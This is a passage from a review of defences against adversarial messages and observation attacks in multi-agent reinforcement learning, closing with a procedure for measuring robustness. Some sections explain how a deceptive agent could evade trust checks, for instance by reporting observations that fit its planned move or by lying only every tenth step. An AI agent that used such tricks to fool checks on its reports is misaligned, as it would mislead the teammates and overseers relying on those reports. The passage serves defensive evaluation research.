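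These attacks were new to the estimator, as Yu and colleagues stress, but not very different from its training examples. One attack still sent random messages, choosing the most harmful of ten, and the gradient attacks had the same goal as the one used in training. The test was therefore harder than the mildest form of zero-shot testing but easier than the one DMAC faced. More importantly, no attacker learned by trial and error how to get a message past the estimator. When Mao and colleagues later trained attackers against ADMAC, it kept only 6% to 65% of its performance in the six settings where it could learn the task.

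An example from Yu and colleagues suggests how an attacker might do this. An agent that has searched a location and found nothing can reject a message that places the target there, but an attacker that knows where the agent has been could name somewhere it hasn't searched. Communication is worthwhile because of messages that carry information the receiver can't get any other way, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that such messages are hard to judge.

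### Checking a sender's actions against its reports

An agent can also judge a sender by its actions. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) uses theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know and intend. Every agent sends its observation along with its usual message. The receiver feeds that observation into its own policy to work out what it would do in the sender's place, then compares the result with the sender's actual move. A mismatch suggests that something is wrong, for example when an agent reports unexplored ground to the north but walks south.

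The comparison allows for harmless differences. An action counts as consistent if its estimated value, given the reported observation, is within a threshold ρ of the best action's value. Each agent starts with full trust in its teammates and updates it at every step t:

- after an expected action, trust rises by s × (consistent actions so far)/t;
- after an unexpected one, it falls by s × (inconsistent actions so far)/t.

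The current level of trust is the probability that the receiver will use the sender's message.

The check needs no training, so the team can face an attacker without having met one before. This is the strictest form of zero-shot test in terms of the team's experience. Piazza and Behzadan tested the check against Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent in the grid-exploration task. The selfish agent learned for 6 million steps against a frozen team. With the check, the team covered about as much ground as with a message filter trained on samples from this environment.

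They then let the team retrain in the selfish agent's presence, which changed the team's message code. The filter now rejected too many honest messages and stopped helping, but the check worked as well as before because it relies on actions rather than the message code. This is an advantage for teams that keep learning. The team had already trained with the attacker, though, so this second result isn't zero-shot. The check also flagged honest agents as untrustworthy more often than it failed to flag the selfish one.

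The selfish agent never trained against the check. An attacker that did could probably evade it just by reporting an observation that fits the move it already planned to make. For example, a predator walking east could report prey far to the east, even if there were none.

The update rule may also restore trust too quickly. Piazza and Behzadan used a step multiplier of 3.7. If that is s in the rule above and trust stays between 0 and 1, a sender that behaves consistently for nine steps and is then caught lying drops from 1 to 0.63. The next consistent action adds about 3, which restores full trust. An attacker could therefore lie every tenth step and remain trusted most of the time.

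The approach assumes that agents can see one another's actions and that they either share a policy or have access to one another's policies. It also relies on a third party to verify each agent's location. These conditions may hold for a fleet of identical warehouse robots but are less likely to hold for vehicles from different manufacturers.

### Predicting what a message should contain

*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Networks* (Parada and Angeloudis) presents TrustCommNet, a defence for connected cars that needs less information about the sender. Each car predicts the other cars' messages from their positions and past behaviour. A small network compares each prediction with the actual message and gives the message a trust score. If the score is too low, the car blocks the message and builds a replacement from its prediction and its own observation. A scheduler then decides which cars should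 communicate.

The attacker uses gradients to compute small changes to messages, meant to make the worst actions more likely. It attacks when a car strongly prefers one action over the others. The tests covered highway driving, intersection crossing and lane merging, with a communication range of 60 metres. Parada and Angeloudis claim zero-shot resilience in most scenarios, near-perfect success rates in fast urban traffic and 50% less disruption on average. Converting the reduction in disruption into a robustness ratio would require the success rates with and without the attack.

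The trial may not have been zero-shot. Parada and Angeloudis say that TrustCommNet had no prior exposure to the attack, which would make this a test of the strictest degree. However, their formula for training the driving policy averages over adversarial messages as well as ordinary experience. This may be a notation error, but if the formula is right, the cars encountered attacks in training. The attacker was also not rewarded for deceiving the trust network, since the attacker's stated goal covers only the cars' actions. A stronger test would reward the attacker for causing bad actions while keeping the trust score high.

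Predictions based on position can also make a true warning look false. If one car sees a pedestrian step out from behind a lorry, its position may not reveal this, so a second car could mistake its warning for a false message. If the second car replaced the warning with its own prediction, it would lose the information it needed to avoid the pedestrian.

*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Herm, a method that focuses on the format of messages. It builds each message from long random vectors that stand for items such as "enemy 2", "health" and "low". The receiver can recover an item by reversing the encoding steps and finding the most similar vector in a dictionary. Moderate noise rarely changes which vector is most similar, and Song and colleagues report that Herm outperforms other methods in various noisy scenarios. However, resistance to noise doesn't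 protect against lies, because an attacker that knew the dictionary could encode "high" instead of "low" in a valid message.

### Why ratios from different papers cannot be ranked

MA3C's ratios of 0.78 to 1.01 look better than DMAC's 0.70 to 0.75, but this doesn't make MA3C the better defence. The attackers had different powers and the scores measured different things:

| Defence | Messages under attack | Size of each change | Score |
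|---|---|---|---|
| MA3C | All of them in the main test | Limited | Success rate, averaged over strong and weak attackers |
| DMAC | Not stated in the main text | Any valid message in the random test | Success rate |
| ADMAC | Up to 30%, chosen at random | Often large | Steps needed to finish |
| Theory-of-mind check | Those of one agent in four | No stated limit | Share of the grid covered |
| TrustCommNet | Those sent at chosen moments | Limited | Success rate and disruption |

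The usual formula does not work for the number of steps a team needs to finish, because fewer steps are better. A team that needs 15 steps without an attack and 30 with one would get a ratio of 2. Inverting the ratio gives 0.5, but this does not show how many teams ran out of time, since episodes end at a fixed limit.

The undefended teams also kept different shares of their clean performance under attack, from 0% to 90% in Yuan and colleagues' tasks and from 29% to 50% in DMAC's. Keeping 75% is impressive where the undefended team keeps 34%, but it would be a poor result in the battle with ten Banelings. None of the published success rates for MA3C and DMAC come with a no-communication baseline, so it's unclear how much of the remaining performance depended on messages.

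Several research groups have tested AME, and their results differ widely. Against trained attackers, it kept 44% to 55% of its clean performance in DMAC's trials, 0% to 98% in those of Yuan and colleagues and 6% to 100% in those of Mao and colleagues. Because results for a single defence vary this much, a gap of 0.2 between two defences from different papers is almost no evidence that one is better. A fair ranking would need the same teams, tasks and attack budget for every defence, with a new attacker trained against each one.

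## Studies of how far a trained attacker can be trusted as a test

Training a new attacker against every defence makes a comparison fair only if the attackers learn equally well. An attacker is a reinforcement learner, so its success depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much its network's weights change at each update. With bad settings, the attacker does little harm, and the team gets a high ratio that overstates its robustness. The most detailed evidence on this comes from studies of single agents, because it is practical to train hundreds of attackers against one small network.

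### Settings that work against one defence fail against another

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, trained simulated robots to run or hop using six defences. The attacker can shift each number in a robot's observations by at most a small amount ε. In PA-AD, the attack they studied most closely, a learned policy picks a harmful action at each step, and a gradient calculation then finds a small change to the observation that pushes the robot towards that action.

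They tried 432 versions of PA-AD on each defence, combining six learning rates for the attacker's policy, six for its critic (the network that estimates its return), two activation functions, three strengths of exploration bonus and two limits on the size of each update. For each defence they listed the most harmful 5% of versions, about 22, and compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of versions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 22 that share four versions have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.10.

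The similarities were low, so the best settings against one defence were mostly not the best against another. A tester who tunes an attacker on an undefended team and reuses its settings on a defended one may therefore mistake the effect of poorly matched settings for robustness. Sun and colleagues ran a similar risk when they gave their attackers in FoodCollector the same settings as the team.

Tuning doesn't always require training hundreds of attackers. The chance that random draws include at least one of the best 5% of settings is 40% with ten draws, 79% with 30 and 95% with 60. Andam and colleagues compared random draws with their full grid of settings for one attack on one defence. Samples of 7 to 56 settings never beat the grid, but the larger samples came closer to its strongest attacks.

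A coding error can weaken an attack even when its settings are good. Andam and colleagues found an error in the published code of SA-Reg, an early defence, that later projects had copied. During training, SA-Reg searches for the small change in observation that most alters the agent's behaviour. The search starts from the unchanged observation, where the gradient is zero, so it needs random noise to move away from that point. An extra factor in the code made this noise far too small early in training, so the search barely moved. A similar error in a message attacker would make any team look robust.

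### Tuning one attack method does not replace trying another

The main comparison used two more attack methods, SA-RL and Robust SARSA (RS). SA-RL learns a policy that chooses the changed observation directly. RS learns to estimate how good each of the victim's actions is, then changes the observation to induce bad ones. Counting repeated seeds, each defence was tested against 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 RS attackers, and each attacker played 1,000 episodes.

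One of the six defences was their own, Advis, which uses episodes the agent has already played to estimate its return under attack. It calculates how likely each action would be if an attacker shifted probability from good actions to bad ones as far as the limit on changes allows, then reweights the episodes to match. Suppose an agent takes a good action 90% of the time, earning 10, and a bad one 10% of the time, earning 0, and an attack could cut the 90% to 60%. In ten typical episodes, the nine good ones each get a weight of 0.6/0.9 and the bad one gets a weight of 0.4/0.1. The weighted average, (9 × 0.667 × 10 + 4 × 0)/10 = 6, is the estimated return under attack. Training can then raise this estimate without running an attacker.

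The results for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, show the lowest return that any version of each attack achieved:

| Defence | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 | 0.07 |
| Radial | 3,114 | 543 | 792 | 824 | 0.17 |
| SA-ATLA | 6,132 | 222 | 379 | 418 | 0.04 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 | 0.28 |
| WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 | 0.03 |
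| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 | 0.47 |

Even after training 600 attackers, a tester who used only SA-RL would give PA-ATLA a ratio of 0.81 and rank it well above Advis. RS lowers PA-ATLA's ratio to 0.28. The standard deviation of returns across episodes was more than 1,000 for both defences, but a gap this large is unlikely to be noise.

Across the three main tasks there were 18 combinations of task and defence. RS was the most harmful attack in ten of them, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one, although some of the margins were negligible. More computation didn't produce a stronger attack. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the same three methods, reports about 172 CPU-hours for RS, 275 for SA-RL and 935 for PA-AD for one defence in one task. The total of 1,382 CPU-hours would occupy a 64-core machine for most of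 a day.

Advis had the highest return under attack in all three tasks. However, Andam and colleagues chose the training settings for every defence partly by how well it did against the full set of attackers, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high. They also searched longer lists of settings for Advis, which gave it more chances to do well.

### The minimum and the average over the worst attackers

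A tester who trains many attackers has to combine their results, and the mean can hide catastrophic failures. Andam and colleagues plotted the returns of five agents against 432 attackers each. The agent with the highest mean and median returns collapsed under some of the attacks, while another agent never had a catastrophic return.

They recommend the minimum score or the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at level α is the mean score against the most harmful share α of the attackers. CVaR equals the ordinary mean at α = 1 and the minimum when α covers a single attacker.

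Suppose two teams, D and E, each win 90% of their episodes without an attacker. Ten attackers trained against each team reduce the win rates to these invented values, sorted from worst to best:

- Team D: 0.10, 0.60, 0.80, 0.80, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90
- Team E: 0.40, 0.40, 0.50, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65

| Measure | Attackers included | Team D | Team E |
|---|---|---|---|
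| Minimum | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| CVaR at 0.3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Mean | 10 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Team D's CVaR at α = 0.2 is (0.10 + 0.60)/2 = 0.35. Team E is better by the minimum and by CVaR at 0.2, but team D is better by the other two measures. The ranking reversed similarly in Walker2d, where Advis beat SA-Reg for α up to 0.02 and lost to it above that.

CVaR also depends on which attackers the tester includes. If the tester adds ten attackers that have no effect on team D, the worst 20% contains four attackers instead of two, and CVaR rises from 0.35 to 0.575 even though the team is exactly as vulnerable as before. The minimum stays at 0.10. The minimum is also the right figure for an attacker who can practise against a copy of the team, because that attacker will use the best attack it finds.

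When win rates are noisy, the lowest one measured across several attackers tends to be too low, so the most harmful attacker needs a second run on new episodes. If ten attackers all reduce the true win rate to 0.50 and play 100 episodes each, the lowest measured win rate will average about 0.42.

### What carries over to messages between agents

The core of the argument also applies to attacks on messages. Messages and observations are both inputs to an agent's policy, and an attacker that learns to falsify either one trains against a frozen victim, with success that depends on the attacker's settings. Nothing about messages suggests that one group of settings would work well against every team, so it is reasonable to assume that a message attacker with a single group of settings can make a team look more robust than it is.

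These numbers don't apply to message attacks, because all six defences protect a single agent with a small network against small changes to its input, whereas many message attackers can send anything. PA-AD's gradient step also works only on inputs that can change gradually, so it can't be used directly on messages made of bits. Defences that count votes are also hard to attack this way, because a small change to a message usually leaves the count unchanged and so provides no gradient to follow.

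An attacker's training settings may matter even more when it attacks through messages. In the vote among three messengers, two attackers that began honest gained little until both lied at once. How much the attackers explore could determine whether they discover that combination. This is a guess, since Andam and colleagues did not test any attack with several senders.

### Robustness to one kind of disturbance predicts little about another

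Testing with a well-tuned attacker still measures robustness to only one kind of threat. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gave an early example in StarCraft. The study attacked teams by making small changes to the agents' observations, and separately by replacing one agent with a "traitor" trained against its frozen teammates. In a battle with five units per side, a team trained with a method called MAPPO won all its episodes without an attack, 66% with altered observations and none with the traitor. Part of the traitor's effect comes from the team losing a fighter, but the test didn't include an idle agent in the same place to show how much.

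In 2025, Li and colleagues studied the question in cooperative teams on a much larger scale. Changing one training setting at a time, they trained 34 versions of the team on each of 18 tasks with five random seeds, for a total of 3,060 teams. Each team went through 27 evaluations: one without disturbances, 13 for robustness, and 13 for resilience, meaning recovery after a disturbance. The 82,620 experiments took about 230,000 GPU hours.

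Six of the 13 disturbances altered observations and six altered actions. Both groups used random noise, a "greedy" attack that does the most harm at the current step, and a learned attack designed to cause long-term harm. Each of these three came in two versions, one applied weakly to all agents and one applied strongly to a single agent. The last disturbance changed the environment, such as the size of obstacles. None of the 13 falsified messages, even in the traffic tasks, where agents receive messages from their neighbours.

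Li and colleagues found that robustness carries over poorly from one disturbance to another, based on correlations between the teams' scores under different disturbances. The correlations were significantly lower between observation, action and environment disturbances than within each group. They were also lower between attacks on one agent and attacks on all agents, though the evidence for that difference in robustness was weaker. Li and colleagues call these disturbances "uncorrelated", which overstates the result because their tests show only that the correlations are lower, not that they are zero.

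Robustness also depended on the learning algorithm. Teams trained with MADDPG, which adds noise to actions throughout training, coped better with disturbed actions, while teams trained with MAPPO or HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations. Training with a disturbance seems to help mainly against that same disturbance.

### Training settings can look like a defence

The teams' own training settings affected clean performance, robustness and resilience more than the choice of algorithm did in nine of the 18 tasks. On average, the following changes helped:

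- a higher learning rate for the critic than for the policy;
- Leaky ReLU, an activation function that still passes on a small signal when its input is negative;
- more exploration during training, for MAPPO and HAPPO;
- separate networks for agents with different roles, instead of one shared network.

Two standard techniques made results worse on average: generalised advantage estimation, which reduces noise in the estimated value of actions, and PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets. Li and colleagues suspect that generalised advantage estimation did badly because rewards in their tasks were sparse and variable. It worked well in a different set of simulated robots, so these recommendations may not apply to every task.

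The best settings found on ordinary teams also raised the robustness of teams trained with ERNIE, a method designed for robustness, by an average of 65.83%. Tuning a defence while leaving the undefended team at default settings could therefore make gains from tuning look like gains from the defence.

Li and colleagues found that robustness keeps changing after clean performance has levelled off, so they saved, and recommend saving, the version of each team with the best combined score for clean performance, robustness and resilience. That version can't score worse than the final one on the evaluations used to choose it. This is sensible for deployment, but a ratio measured with the same attackers used to select the team will be too high, so the final measurement needs new attackers.

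### Searching for failures without an attacker

Some teams fail with no interference at all. Gross and colleagues look for starting positions that lead to such failures, using a method called DisQ. It relies on the fact that cooperating agents share a reward, so well-trained agents should expect similar returns from the same situation. DisQ takes each agent i's highest Q-value, Qᵢ, and adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

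D(s) = Σ |Qᵢ − Qⱼ|, over every pair of agents i and j.

If three predators predict returns of 10, 12 and 20 from a starting position, D is the sum of the pairwise differences, 2 + 10 + 8 = 20. A large D suggests that the agents predict different outcomes. DisQ measures D in 25 trial episodes, sets a threshold that D exceeds in about 10% of starting positions, and runs only episodes that start above it. Rejecting a position takes one pass through each agent's network instead of a whole episode.

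The starting positions were either drawn at random or chosen by a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the positions that have produced the lowest rewards so far. An episode counted as a failure if its reward was in roughly the lowest 5% of rewards from random starts. By this definition, even an excellent team fails in about 5% of randomly started episodes, so the results show how well a method finds unusually bad episodes, but not how unsafe a team is.

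In a game where a speaker tells a listener which landmark to approach, the results for separately trained agents were:

| Search method | Episodes run | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5.0% |
| Genetic | 25,000 | 2,691 | 10.8% |
| Random with DisQ | 4,310 | 491 | 11.4% |
| Genetic with DisQ | 4,444 | 1,008 | 22.7% |

DisQ also raised the failure rate in most versions of a game where agents spread out to cover landmarks. But in one version with three agents and a shared network, random search with DisQ found failures in only 3.4% of episodes, fewer than random search alone. DisQ made no useful difference in a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, because the starting positions had little effect on the outcome. With a shared network, 85% of the failures in that game showed no large disagreement at any step.

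The method also needs access to accurate Q-values for each agent, so it works poorly on half-trained teams. A low reward doesn't prove that coordination broke down, since one agent may have played badly.

Such a search can find rare failures of the unattacked team that a trained attacker misses. The attacker usually plays from ordinary starting positions, and the clean score averages over the same positions, so these failures barely affect the ratio. A tester could also run the attacker from the positions that DisQ selects, where false messages might do more damage because the agents already disagree. Gross and colleagues did not try this. A search without an attacker doesn't measure the effect of false messages, and it can't prove that a team has no bad starting positions.

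A more basic problem is that these teams may hardly have used their messages. If so, their robustness ratio would be close to 1 against any message attacker. In one check, the listener finished closest to a wrong landmark in almost every failure, but also in about 64% of the other episodes. In the standard version of this game, which has three landmarks, a listener that ignored the speaker and picked one at random would be wrong about 67% of the time.

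### A measurement procedure

The following procedure combines these findings with those from the message experiments.

1. **State the attack budget and what the attacker knows.** Give the number of false messages, the team size, any limit on the size of changes and the attacker's access to the team. Doubling the size limit in Walker2d cut Advis's lowest return under RS from 3,190 to 910. In the vehicle experiments of Tu and colleagues, the ratio for the same detector ranged from 0.09 to 0.99 depending on what the attacker knew.
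2. **Train several teams, and tune them all equally.** Use at least five seeds for each method, as Li and colleagues did, and give undefended teams the same search over training settings as defended ones. Otherwise the comparison may measure luck or tuning.
3. **Train a no-communication baseline.** A team like the speaker and listener above can get a ratio near 1 because its messages never mattered.
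4. **Freeze each team and measure its clean performance.** Search for bad starting positions as well, since the average can hide failures that need no attacker.
5. **Attack with several methods.** Start with random and computed messages, which are cheap, then train attackers. PA-ATLA's ratio of 0.81 against hundreds of SA-RL attackers fell to 0.28 against RS.
6. **Tune a fresh attacker for each team.** The strongest settings overlap little between defences. About 60 random settings give a 95% chance of including one of the best 5%, and if that is too expensive, the report should say how many the tester tried.
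7. **Train each attacker until its curve is flat.** The attacker that Xue and colleagues stopped at a preset level of damage might have done more. If the curve was flat from the start, run the same code against a team with a known weakness.
8. **Retrain the attackers against any defence, with the defence switched on.** The filter of Xue and colleagues looked far more effective before they did this than after. If attackers helped to choose or train the defence, leave them out of the final test.
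9. **Rerun the most harmful attacker on new episodes, and report the values behind the ratio.** Give clean, attacked and baseline performance for each team, and add CVaR only alongside the minimum and the list of attackers. In HalfCheetah, another of the simulated robots, Radial kept 99% of its return and Advis 86%, yet Advis still earned slightly more under attack, with 4,111 points against 4,028.
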